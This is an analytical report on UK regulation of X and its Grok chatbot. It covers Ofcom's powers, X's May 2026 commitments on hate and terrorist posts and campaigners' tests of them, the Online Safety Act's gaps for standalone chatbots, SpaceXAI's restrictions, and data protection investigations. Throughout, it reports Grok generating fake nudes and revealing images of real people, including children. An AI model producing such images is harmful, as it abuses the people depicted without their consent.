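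An order over the January images now looks very unlikely, because any breach would have to be continuing. The case for an interim order was probably strongest in the first week or so of January, before X restricted the Grok account. Ofcom would now need to show that X's risk assessment or systems are still inadequate, and persuade a judge that this justifies disrupting the platform.

Griffiths suggested to the Lords committee that Parliament could let Ofcom seek an order when a breach has ended but could easily resume, or when a company has complied but refuses to pay its fine. Parliament could also lower the threshold for interim orders, so that a suspected breach would be enough if the case was urgent and there was a risk of serious harm. Griffiths's most useful idea for a case like Grok was a power to make the platform itself take urgent action while an investigation continues. With that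 power, Ofcom might have been able to tell X in early January to switch off the editing feature, without threatening access to the rest of the site.

### The argument over censorship and jurisdiction

When Musk made his accusation of censorship in January, he also asked why the British government was "so fascist", City AM reported. Sarah Rogers of the US State Department said Britain was "contemplating a Russia-style X ban to protect [women] from bikini images". The prime minister's spokesperson replied that the government was "fully committed to the right to free speech" and that the content Grok had created was unacceptable.

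Rogers's description was unfair in important ways. Ofcom had not applied to block X, and its investigation also covered fake nudes and sexualised images of children. But she was right that many of the images showed women in bikinis, and some of those images may have been legal. She also had grounds to raise a possible ban, because Ofcom listed blocking among its powers on the day it opened the case.

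The free speech objection is much stronger against a block than against a fine. Ofcom could fine X for launching an image editor without assessing the risks, and X would not have to delete any lawful posts. Large fines might still make platforms remove too much. The Act provides some protection against this, because section 22 requires X to consider free expression, and Ofcom must also consider it before requiring X to scan public posts.

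American critics also object to a British regulator telling a US-owned platform what to do. Ofcom answers that any company serving people in the UK has to follow UK law, and that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. The limit on the steps Ofcom can order supports this, as does X's promise in January to block certain images only where they were illegal.

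X's arguments in the High Court were more modest than Musk's. It challenged Ofcom's demands for data partly on human rights grounds, but the judges rejected both that claim and its argument about proportionality, according to The Legal 500. They did not have to decide whether a fine over Grok would restrict free expression.

Jurisdiction could still matter if X refused to pay. Ofcom can use bailiffs to seize assets in the UK, but collecting money abroad can depend on whether a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. Hostility in Washington would be a bigger problem for Ofcom if it had to pursue X's assets in the United States.

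## X's commitments on hate and terrorist content, and the first results

Ofcom has not used any of these penalties over hate and terrorist posts on X. Instead, it accepted three public promises from the company in May 2026. It is still not satisfied with what X takes down.

### From the Heaton Park attack to Ofcom's review

After the attack on the Heaton Park synagogue in October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) studied how people on X treated British Jews who were grieving in public. It examined replies to 125 posts by 13 prominent people, according to The JC's *Exclusive study reveals flood of blood curdling Jew hate following Manchester attack*. Each of the 13 had received at least five anti-Jewish replies. Some replies called for more killings, while others told Jews to leave Britain or blamed Israel for the attack. CCDH told the newspaper that all the posts it quoted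 were still up.

ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, also found an increase in abuse, with antisemitic slurs on X rising by 28% in the five days after the attack. Danny Stone, who runs the Antisemitism Policy Trust, claimed a much larger increase over three years, from about half a million antisemitic posts on X a year to a million a day. That would be a 730-fold increase, but PoliticsHome's *Cross-Party MPs Demand Ofcom Investigation Into Antisemitism On X*, which quotes him, does not explain how the posts were counted.

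The Labour MP Joani Reid, who chairs the all-party parliamentary group against antisemitism, asked Ofcom to investigate X in a letter with 34 signatories. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, replied on 1 December that every community organisation Ofcom had spoken to was seeing significant volumes of extreme hatred online. She said illegal posts were staying up after people had reported them, which suggested that platforms needed to improve their moderation, according to Nation.Cymru.

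Ofcom's new compliance programme therefore focused on how platforms handle reported posts. Ofcom planned to finish reviewing the first platform, which it did not name, by April 2026. That platform was probably X, because X made its commitments a few weeks after that deadline.

### What happened to the posts campaigners reported

Ofcom took evidence from at least eight organisations. Good Law Project, a group that campaigns through the courts, provided the most useful evidence for judging X because it reported posts to X and recorded what happened.

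For its *Complaint concerning X Corp* (2025), Good Law Project collected 100 posts that it suspected of stirring up racial or religious hatred, a crime under the Public Order Act 1986. It reported each one through X's form for complaints under the Online Safety Act. X removed three and withheld five. It said it had made 13 others less visible, which leaves a post on the platform with a warning attached. It decided that 35 did not break its rules and never answered the other 44 reports.

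Good Law Project's *Complaint concerning X Corp* (2026), written with the anti-extremism group HOPE not hate, followed in March. Counter-terrorism experts had picked out posts linked to terrorist organisations, and HOPE not hate had collected posts that it considered incitement to violence.

| Posts | Had anyone reported them? | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| 100 suspected of stirring up hatred | Yes, through X's Online Safety Act form | Removed 3, withheld 5, made 13 less visible, left 79 alone |
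| 30 linked to groups banned in the UK | Yes | Removed 1 |
| 95 linked to groups banned in the US or under UK sanctions | Yes | Removed 7 |
| 120 suspected of inciting violence | Not when collected | 115 still up after 30 days |
| The 35 most severe of those 120 | Yes, through X's built-in flagging service | Blocked 7 in the UK, removed 1, left 26 up; 1 not accounted for |

These samples cannot show what share of all illegal posts X removes. Good Law Project called its first sample "a very limited data set", and it had started its search by asking Grok to find racist posts. Campaigners, not courts, decided which posts were probably illegal. In its second letter, the group said its terrorism posts were not representative.

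The 95 posts are the weakest evidence, because supporting a group on an American list is not necessarily a crime in Britain, so X may have been entitled to leave some of them up. The 115 posts that stayed up are better evidence of whether X looks for illegal content unprompted than of how it handles complaints.

The 30 posts linked to groups banned in the UK are harder for X to explain. One report, which Good Law Project made on 2 December 2025, was about an account with more than 71,000 followers. Its profile described it as the official account of the deputy secretary-general of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group banned in the UK. The account was still active when Good Law Project wrote to Ofcom in March.

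The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) gave Ofcom a different kind of evidence. Its report *Fuelling Hate* (2025) examined 322 widely viewed posts about Muslims or migrants by six accounts, including that of the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. An AI classifier flagged 4,379 replies as promoting violence. When the researchers tested the classifier, 95% of the replies it flagged were correctly identified, so false positives would not change the total much. But the replies had about 383,000 views in total, or fewer than 90 each on average, and CCDH counted replies it had found rather than replies X had refused to remove.

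The day after X made its promises, a member of the public asked Ofcom for this evidence, arguing that some of the campaigning organisations behind it could be partisan or have vested interests. Ofcom released part of it in July. It withheld the rest, along with its own assessments, citing business confidentiality, the need for staff to deliberate freely, and the risk of helping offenders. In May, Ofcom had said only that the evidence pointed to illegal material persisting on "some of the largest social media sites".

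### The three commitments

X made these promises on 15 May 2026:

- **Review times.** X will review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average. It will review at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It measures both over three months, and both cover only reports made through its dedicated UK tool for illegal content.
- **Work with experts.** X will engage with outside experts about its reporting systems. Some organisations had told Ofcom that they sent X many reports and could not tell whether anyone had received them or acted on them.
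- **Accounts of banned groups.** X will withhold an account in the UK if somebody reports it for posting illegal terrorist content and X determines that a terrorist organisation banned in the UK runs it, or that someone runs it on the organisation's behalf.

X also agreed to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

X's promise on banned groups is narrower than some headlines suggested. X did not promise to search for accounts run by or for these groups, and it decides for itself who is behind an account. The promise does not cover an admirer of Hezbollah who has no link to the organisation, although X would still have to deal with any illegal posts. People outside the UK can still see a withheld account.

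The promise on experts is the vaguest. X did not publicly commit to a number of meetings, a deadline for answering the organisations, or any change to its systems as a result, so it is difficult to say that X has broken the promise.

### How the time targets work

Suppose X receives 1,000 reports in three months, and reviews 850 of them in 10 hours each and the other 150 in 100 hours each. The mean review time would be 23.5 hours, and 85% of the reviews would take less than 48 hours. X would meet both targets, even though 150 reports would take more than four days to review.

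If X dealt with the 850 reports almost instantly, the other 150 could take even longer, an average of 160 hours (nearly a week), without pushing the overall mean above 24 hours. X might have good reasons to take longer over some reports, such as a post in a language few of its moderators read, but the published targets would also allow the slow cases to be the most dangerous ones.

Ofcom needed both targets because a company could meet one while performing badly on the other. Neither target measures whether the moderator makes the right decision, as the last two rows show.

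| How X handles 1,000 reports | Mean | Reviewed within 48 hours | Targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 in 10 hours, 150 in 100 hours | 23.5 hours | 85% | Both |
| 800 in 5 hours, 200 in 90 hours | 22 hours | 80% | 24-hour mean only |
| All in 30 hours, every decision correct | 30 hours | 100% | 48-hour target only |
| All in 1 hour, every post left up | 1 hour | 100% | Both |

If 400 of the 1,000 posts were illegal, the company in the third row would remove all 400 but miss one target, while the company in the last row would meet both targets without removing any. The targets may also slightly reward carelessness, since less careful reviews are quicker to finish.

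In Good Law Project's first test, X replied to 56 reports, each within 24 hours. On those reports it was already as fast as it would promise to be six months later, but it removed or withheld only eight of the posts.

X may have reviewed the 44 unanswered reports without telling anyone, or it may never have looked at them. If it never looked, it reviewed only 56% of the reports in time and would have failed the 48-hour target. Ofcom has not said publicly how X must count reports still waiting for review when the quarter ends. Leaving them out would make the mean review time look shorter than it was.

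X had promised only to review the reported posts, but many people took the targets to be about removal. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) announced that Ofcom had forced X to remove at least 85% of reported terror and hate posts within 48 hours. Two of the supporters Ofcom quoted in its announcement made a similar mistake by referring to "removal times" and "targets for takedowns".

### Which reports count

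British Future, a think tank that works on immigration and race, tested X as soon as Ofcom announced the commitments. That Friday it reported 33 posts to X that used a racist slur against prominent British Asians, including the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood. All 33 were still up on Monday, according to PoliticsHome's *X Accused Of Failing To Remove Racist Abuse Despite New Ofcom Commitments* (2026). X had sent automatic acknowledgements for 28 of the reports within about a minute, but had not acknowledged the other five.

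One weekend's results could not show whether X had broken its promise, because it had committed to averages over three months. X also told British Future that reports made through other channels "do not count toward the specific expedited review targets", according to DESIblitz's *British Future reported 33 posts containing the P-word*. X later restricted 20 of the 33 posts in the UK, apparently after Ofcom became involved, and left the other 13 unrestricted.

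British Future reported nine more posts on 26 May. It said X failed to act on six of them because the think tank had used the reporting route for "hate, abuse or harassment". X acted on the other three only after the think tank reported them as illegal. Nine posts are too few to show how X's system works, but Avaes Mohammad of British Future said its research had found the same pattern, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s X accused of allowing anti-South Asian racist slurs*.

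If Mohammad is right, a user who reports a racist threat under "hate" has chosen the less effective option. This is odd, because X's own rules ban attacks on people over their race and should cover more posts than the criminal law does. The difference also limits what X's quarterly figures can show, because they leave out everyone who used the ordinary route, including people who don't know the other one exists.

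X can exclude those reports from its targets, but its legal duties still cover them. The Act requires a company to remove illegal content swiftly once it learns of it by any means, including an ordinary complaint. The reporting route also doesn't fully explain X's record, because Good Law Project used the Online Safety Act form for the first 100 posts it reported and X still left most of them up.

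British Future also complained that X did not suspend any of the accounts responsible. One of them had posted the N-word dozens of times in a short period, according to IBTimes UK's *X Under Fire After Dozens of Racist N-Word and P-Word Posts*. X's three commitments would not have required a suspension, since they do not cover repeat offenders who have no link to a banned group.

### The first quarterly report

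X met both time targets in the first quarter, and Ofcom told it to keep meeting them as a minimum. But Ofcom did not publish the mean review time, the share of reports X reviewed within 48 hours, the number of reports, or the number of posts X removed. X does not appear to have published these figures either.

Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether X met the targets easily or barely. A mean of two hours and a mean of 23 hours would both pass. Ofcom also gave no earlier figures to support its view that X had become faster, and it may not have measured the two periods in the same way.

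Ofcom was also vague about its "ongoing concerns" over removal, which could be that X rejects too many valid reports or that it takes too long to act after deciding a post is illegal. Campaigners' evidence suggests that rejected reports are the main problem. Ofcom said it would keep pressing X on its "content moderation outcomes", which shows that it does not regard the time targets as enough.

Ofcom had received mixed reports about the "sustained delivery" of X's work with experts. The word "sustained" may mean that X contacted some organisations at first and then lost interest, though Ofcom did not say which organisations were unhappy or why. It did not mention the third commitment, so the public does not know whether X has withheld any accounts belonging to banned groups. Ofcom could have published the number of withheld accounts without revealing much about how X works, although the law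 limits what it can disclose about a company without the company's consent.

### How Ofcom can check X's figures

Ofcom said it would compare X's figures with "our own tests", but did not describe them. It could report posts through X's UK tool and time the replies. This would reveal a large exaggeration, such as X claiming a mean of 10 hours when replies to Ofcom's reports took 60. But Ofcom would see only its own reports, so to check the mean for all UK users it would need X's records, which it has the power to demand.

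Judging the decisions is harder, because the removal rate doesn't show whether they were correct. People report many posts that are unpleasant but legal, and X should reject those reports. Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 reported posts are illegal, and that X removes 300 posts, of which 250 are illegal. Its removal rate is 30%, but it has left up 150 illegal posts and removed 50 lawful ones. To find such errors, someone has to take a sample of the reports and decide each one again.

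In May, Ofcom announced a large-scale analysis of how quickly and effectively several platforms, including X, deal with illegal hate and terrorist content once they know about it. Ofcom explained in August that it can also bring in an independent expert to assess a particular problem at a company, but it has not said that it has done so at X.

In August, Ofcom also tested Instagram, Facebook, X and Telegram, using much the same method as in the earlier audit of X and Grok. It said only that the tests were meant to strengthen the evidence for its online safety priorities, and did not mention X's commitments, hate or terrorism. It is therefore unclear whether these were the tests Ofcom had in mind in October.

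Ofcom's *Online Safety in 2025* (2025) gives some reason to suspect a connection, because it listed better removal of terrorist and illegal hate content among six areas the industry had to work on in 2026. But the other five included age checks and the safety of women and girls, and the August tests could have been about any of them.

### What happens if X misses a target

The commitments are voluntary, so X would not break the Online Safety Act merely because its mean review time rose to 30 hours. To fine X, Ofcom would have to open an investigation and show that X had breached one of its legal duties, such as the duty to have systems that remove illegal content swiftly. A missed target would be useful evidence in such a case, particularly since X had agreed that the target was achievable.

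Meeting the targets does not protect X from an investigation either. X could review every report within an hour and still be in breach if its moderators routinely left illegal posts up. Meeting the targets might even weaken X's defence, because X could hardly argue that it had been too busy to look at the reports.

Ofcom says it may open an investigation when a company fails to make changes it has asked for, and it gives pornography sites without age checks as an example. It has also used the threat of an investigation with the messaging company Snap. Ofcom thought Snap's risk assessment for illegal content understated the dangers on its service and believed it had grounds for enforcement, but it gave Snap a final opportunity to address the concerns instead of opening a formal case.

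British Future thinks Ofcom was too gentle with X. Katwala and Mohammad (2026), in *OfCom should state clearly that X is not upholding legal duties*, pointed out that Ofcom had promised in December not to hesitate over formal enforcement if it found significant concerns. They said X had failed to act on more than 95% of the posts they reported that used a racist slur. They accepted that voluntary promises might bring quicker results than sanctions, but thought Ofcom could also say plainly that X was failing to meet its duties.

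That is harder than they suggest, because Ofcom would normally have to investigate and give X a chance to respond before declaring a breach. Their criticism still has merit. Ofcom said publicly that reported material was persisting on large platforms, then accepted promises from X that included no target for removing it. Five months later, Ofcom's remaining concern was the removal of that material.

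The best argument for Ofcom's approach is its speed. Ofcom obtained the commitments less than six months after starting the programme and had the first data five months later. The formal Grok investigation had produced no provisional decision by the October update, nine months after it opened. Ofcom could have asked X for more, such as a target for the accuracy of its decisions, checked by an outside reviewer, but it has not said whether it tried.

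### What campaigners thought of the deal

Ofcom included three supportive statements in its May announcement. They may not represent the full range of opinion, since a regulator is unlikely to quote its harshest critics in its own press release.

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist content, gave the warmest response. He called the deal a powerful example of what constructive dialogue between regulators and platforms could achieve, and hoped other companies would follow. Iman Atta of Tell MAMA, which records anti-Muslim hate, cautiously welcomed the commitments and said the test was "what is delivered". Stone, who had called Ofcom timid in November, said the commitments were a good start but that X was failing in many ways to tackle open racism.

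CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, attributed the commitments to "sustained campaigning" after Heaton Park, according to The Times of Israel's *X agrees to UK crackdown on hate speech, terror content* (2026). The JC's *Chief Rabbi warns tidal wave of anti-Jewish invective on X fuelling violence* reported that, on the day of the announcement, CCDH published new findings about antisemitic abuse on X, including posts aimed at the Chief Rabbi, after a stabbing attack in Golders Green, north London.

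### The risk to lawful speech

Pressure on X to remove more posts could also lead it to remove legal ones. British law on hatred is narrower than many people assume, especially on religion. Stirring up religious hatred is a crime only if the words are threatening and the person intends to stir it up. The Public Order Act expressly protects criticism, ridicule and insult of religions. For racial hatred, abusive or insulting words can be enough if they are likely to stir it up.

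Among the replies CCDH found after Heaton Park, a call to murder Jews is easy to judge, but a claim that Israel staged the attack is harder. The claim is false and cruel but may well be lawful, and a moderator trying to finish within 24 hours might not stop to check.

The time targets do not directly encourage X to delete too much, because deciding to leave a post up counts as much as deciding to remove it. The greater risk is that Ofcom might next judge X on how many reported posts it removes, since X could then satisfy it by removing almost anything people complained about. Ofcom knows that moderation can go too far. In December it was concerned that platforms were hiding harmless content from children, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*.

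X has been open about its reluctance to remove offensive posts. Good Law Project quoted an X policy document that described the platform as reflecting real conversations, including "offensive, controversial, and/or bigoted" views, and took this as a sign that X was only pretending to comply with the Act. But this is a legitimate policy for lawful posts, and the Act does not require X to change it for them.

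The campaigners' tests could not have shown whether X was removing posts it should have left up, because they all began with posts that the campaigners thought X should take down. X would know how often users successfully appeal against its decisions, but Ofcom did not mention appeals in its October update.

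## The separate Grok app: why the Act barely reaches it, and what SpaceXAI restricted

SpaceXAI's restrictions on the standalone Grok app are voluntary, as are X's promises on hate and terrorist posts. Ofcom could have opened a formal case against X over those posts, but it says the Online Safety Act gives it no power over most of the pictures the app makes.

### Ofcom's test for chatbots

Ofcom explained how it reads the law in Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), which it published 11 days before the editing feature launched on X. A chatbot falls outside the Act altogether if it meets three conditions:

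- it lets people interact only with the chatbot, not with other users
- it does not search more than one website or database when it answers
- it cannot generate pornographic content

Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) says standalone chatbots are not currently in scope of the Act. That is too broad a claim for Grok, which can search the web and could make pornographic pictures in the UK until SpaceXAI blocked them. The Act therefore applies to only some of what the app produces.

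Part 3 of the Act contains the duties on illegal content and child safety, including those Ofcom is testing X against. In its February update, Ofcom said that Part 3 covers AI-generated content only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or through search results. Part 5 requires services that publish pornographic images, video or audio to use highly effective age checks. A company can comply with Part 5 by keeping children out, whether or not the person in a picture consented to it.

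Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague to the Grok app, asks for a realistic nude, and keeps the result on his phone. Part 3 does not apply if Grok made the picture without searching the internet, because he has not shared it with anyone. Part 5 probably applies, since a fake nude is likely to be pornographic, but it would only require SpaceXAI to check that he is an adult. He has committed a crime if he did this on or after 6 February 2026, when the offence of creating such images took effect, but the Act did not require SpaceXAI to stop him.

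If he then posts the picture on X, it becomes user-generated content, and X's duties on illegal content apply as they would to a picture made without AI. SpaceXAI still has no duty under Part 3 merely because its app made the picture.

Part 5 requires SpaceXAI to keep children from seeing pornography. This duty applies if a 14-year-old asks the app for a pornographic picture of an adult who does not exist, even if the picture is legal and the child never shows it to anyone.

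The Act thus gives SpaceXAI a clear duty over lawful pornography but hardly any over illegal pictures that adults make in private, even sexual images of children. A private picture of the colleague in a bikini is probably not pornographic, so neither part would cover it. Parliament probably did not intend this. *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK* (Ziady, 2026) points out that chatbots were much less capable when the Act was passed in 2023.

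### What Ofcom said in February

When Ofcom opened its investigation into X in January, it said it was also assessing whether to investigate xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called. On 3 February it said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok. It was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks of the service and considering a separate case over age checks, which would fall under Part 5.

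Ofcom left some doubt about whether a picture must actually be shared to be in scope. The main text of its update says a chatbot's picture is in scope if it "can be shared with other users of the chatbot", but a note underneath refers to content that users do share. The difference could matter a lot for Grok, because Ofcom's October update mentions people sharing pictures in the app or through links. If a picture only had to be shareable, Part 3 might cover much of what the app produces.

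Ofcom seems to have taken the narrower view. The Act's definition of a user-to-user service gives the broader view some support, because it refers to content that another user "may" encounter. In October Ofcom said it would keep talking to SpaceXAI about the "wider application of the Act" to the app. That could include this question, but Ofcom did not elaborate.

### What SpaceXAI restricted

Ofcom listed three restrictions in its October update. SpaceXAI introduced all three after contact with Ofcom, which had not ordered it to do so.

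| Restriction | When SpaceXAI introduced it | What it covers | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing images of real people | January 2026, around the time Ofcom opened the X investigation | Generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis | Ofcom does not say |
| Pornographic images | Later; Ofcom gives no date | Viewing, generating or sharing pornography made with the app's image generator, in the app or through links | UK IP addresses |
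| Companion chatbots | Later; Ofcom gives no date | Sexually explicit conversations with companions, including one called Ani | UK users |

Ofcom has published no measurements of how well any of these restrictions work. The January tests by The Verge and Reuters, in which the chatbot still made revealing images, are discouraging but inconclusive. Neither outlet published separate UK results, so the block may have let some images through or may have worked only in some countries. Ofcom did not mention the block in its February update, although much of that update was about standalone Grok.

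The second restriction goes further than Part 5 requires. SpaceXAI could have kept pornography available to adults and checked their ages, but it blocked pornographic images for everyone with a UK IP address. This was probably simpler, and users do not have to prove their age. It may also reduce Ofcom's power over the app. A chatbot that cannot generate pornography meets the third condition in Ofcom's test, so a perfectly effective block might take Grok outside Part 5. If SpaceXAI lifted the block, it would need proper age checks.

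The law gives much less support to the January block. SpaceXAI could lift it at any time, and Ofcom could do little about private pictures of real people in bikinis. This is a serious weakness, because the block covers the kind of abuse that caused the scandal.

The limits on companion chatbots, which are designed for role-play or conversation with a character, may also go beyond the Act. Ofcom's explanation of the pornography rules lists images, video and audio but not text, so a typed sexual conversation may fall outside them. SpaceXAI's restriction covers such conversations for UK adults as well as children.

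Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, published in late November, reports that 81% of 2,004 surveyed children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of the users aged 13 to 17, 35% had role-played with one. These figures cover chatbots in general, so they do not show how many children talked to Ani or how many of the conversations were sexual.

### The limits of blocking by location

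A company can estimate which country somebody is in from their IP address, which identifies their internet connection. The estimate can be wrong, and people can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be somewhere else. The government said in February that it was considering limits on children's use of VPNs. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned that making VPN users verify their age could undermine a service meant to protect their privacy, according to the firm's *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*.

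A block that determined users can avoid may still be worth having, because it protects children who come across pornography by accident and makes casual misuse less convenient.

But blocking by location suits pornography better than fake images of real people. Blocking British users can help keep children in Britain from seeing pornography, but it does not stop someone in another country from uploading a photograph of a woman in Leeds and getting a fake image of her undressed. The January block would have to work worldwide to protect her fully, and Ofcom has not said whether it does.

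### The promise to close the gap

The government was already looking at how to regulate chatbots before the Grok scandal. On 16 February Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that it would act. In a press release quoted in PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* (2026), the government promised to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties".

Parliament did not do that directly. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives ministers a power to amend the Online Safety Act through regulations, but by itself it imposes no duty on SpaceXAI. Ministers can use the power to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. It covers any internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service that is. The regulations could:

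- give AI companies duties like X's on risk assessment, prevention, reporting and complaints
- apply those duties to all illegal AI-generated content, even where X's equivalent duty covers only priority content
- make AI companies report AI-generated content involving child sexual abuse or exploitation
- let Ofcom demand information from AI companies and fine them
- cover services based abroad, if they have links with the UK
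- exempt particular kinds of AI service

The most important change for Grok is that regulations made under the new power need not be limited to user-generated content, so they could cover the man's private picture of his colleague. SpaceXAI might then have to assess the risk of people making such pictures and take proportionate steps to prevent it.

Ministers have had this power since the Act became law on 29 April but do not appear to have used it. In late November Ofcom still described the duties on illegal content as something the government "plans to introduce", and said some chatbots remained outside the law. Ministers must give Parliament a progress report by 31 December 2026, unless they present draft regulations before then. Both Houses would have to approve the draft.

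Other online safety regulations are due sooner. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says ministers will present a first set before the end of the year, and the changes will take effect in spring 2027. These rules mainly concern a ban on social media for under-16s, so they would not necessarily give SpaceXAI any duties on illegal images.

The government also plans to ban under-18s from sexualised chatbots. Another new power, in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, might help. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that ministers can use it to make companies keep children under a given age away from a service or particular features. This could give legal force to limits like those on Ani, at least for children.

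### Why the Lords wanted a criminal offence

The House of Lords voted to go further on 18 March. It approved amendments by Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and campaigner on children's online safety, that would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produces certain dangerous content. Releasing a chatbot without assessing it for that risk would also have been a crime. The maximum sentence would have been five years.

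For adult users, the proposed offences covered content that promoted terrorism or violence, or threatened national security or public safety, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). For users under 18, they also covered pornography and material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, among other things.

Kidron thought the government's power was too vague. She told the Lords that it did not define a chatbot, dealt only with illegal harms, did nothing to improve enforcement and would still leave families with nowhere to take a complaint (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She said officials had told her that they intended to narrow the scope later and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI.

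Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, defended the government's approach in the Commons on 14 April. She argued that regulation would reach foreign companies, and that the Lords' version would not cover image generators that make non-consensual images of women, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Chi Onwurah contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Her second point is a good one, because the proposed offences would have done little about the Grok scandal. A fake nude of an adult does not normally promote terrorism or violence.

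MPs rejected the chatbot offences that day (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). The government offered the progress report instead. Kidron called this "process not action" when the bill returned to the Lords, according to Parallel Parliament. The final Act contains the report but not her proposed offences.

Her complaint looks reasonable, because more than nine months after Starmer's promise, no new duties on chatbots are in force. The government says in its defence that it could not write detailed duties into the bill before consulting and gathering evidence about which ones would work. That is a fair reason not to rush, but the government had promised in its February announcement to "move fast".

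Extending the Act would not guarantee quick enforcement either. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told Jones that enforcement was slow or non-existent even for chatbots whose ability to search already brought them under the Act.

### Do chatbots need their own rules?

The best argument for amending the Act is that the present distinction makes little sense to victims, because an illegal picture can harm them whether a chatbot posts it publicly or gives it to one person who might send it on later. In its memorandum on the power, the UK government argued that some chatbots escape regulation because of "certain technicalities" in how they operate. Regulations also let ministers respond to new technology without waiting for another bill.

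Fava objected that Parliament designed the Act's rules for social media and search services. He thought chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would make an already complicated law even more complicated. He would prefer laws that set objectives and let companies decide how to meet them.

The government accepts part of this, acknowledging in its memorandum that chatbots work differently from social media and search engines, and saying that ministers want to write "more tailored duties" for them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether those duties belong in the existing Act. Chris Sherwood, chief executive of the children's charity NSPCC, called for a new Online Safety Act that would emphasise product safety, according to PC Gamer.

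The example of the man and his colleague shows where Fava is right. A duty like X's to take down illegal content quickly would achieve little if the only copy of a picture is on the phone of the man who asked for it. A reporting button would not help the colleague, because she does not know the picture exists. But duties of risk assessment and prevention would work well for chatbots. Before releasing an image generator, SpaceXAI could test whether it undresses people and make it refuse such requests. Ministers could apply these duties to Grok without copying every rule that applies to X.

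Critics have also objected to the breadth of the power, including one quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. Kidron complained that one person in one department could rewrite a law that Parliament had debated for years. However, ministers can use the power only for the two purposes in the Act, cannot change its definition of harm, and need Parliament's approval. But MPs and peers can normally only accept or reject such regulations, not amend them.

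Stephenson Harwood point out that the power, even used in full, would not cover content that is harmful but legal. Some pictures of real people in bikinis would probably remain lawful, so SpaceXAI would still largely decide whether Grok makes them.

### Could SpaceXAI commit a crime?

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the new offence of making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images covers online services as well as downloadable software, and both companies and individuals can commit it. A director who consents to the company's offence also commits a crime.

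Prosecutors would find it hard to use the offence against SpaceXAI, because Grok is a general chatbot with many other uses. The offence covers acts abroad by British people and companies, but SpaceXAI is American, so prosecutors would probably have to show that it had supplied Grok in England and Wales.

The offence still gives SpaceXAI a reason to keep the January block, because the company would struggle to claim it had taken all reasonable steps against misuse if it removed a working filter.

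The parallel offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse images will carry up to five years in prison once it is in force. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence targets AI models "optimised" to create such material. It seems unlikely to apply to Grok merely because some users misuse the app.

### The data protection investigation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can act on private images more easily than Ofcom can. Data protection law applies when a company processes information about an identifiable person, which can include a photograph of their face. It applies whether or not users share the resulting image with each other. The ICO can therefore investigate what happens when a man uploads his colleague's photograph to the Grok app, even if nobody else sees the new picture.

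The ICO contacted X and xAI in early January and opened formal investigations of both companies about a month later. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently when they developed Grok and made it available, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful altered images. Hunton's *UK ICO Opens Inquiry Into Grok AI Over Non-Consensual Sexual Imagery Allegations* (2026) says the ICO will study the companies' legal justifications and technical design choices.

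Data protection law could also cover some pictures that are not criminal. A company might break it by unfairly using a woman's photograph to make a revealing picture of her, even if the picture did not count as an intimate image. But the law is less useful for pictures of people who do not exist, and it does not replace age checks for pornography.

Canada's privacy commissioner has already ruled against the companies under Canadian privacy law. The ruling shows that a privacy regulator can rule on Grok's image tool without first classifying Grok as a social network or a search engine, though it does not bind the ICO, which applies British law.

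When the ICO opened the investigations, it had reached no view on whether either company had broken the law. It said it would not comment further while the investigations continued, and it does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December.
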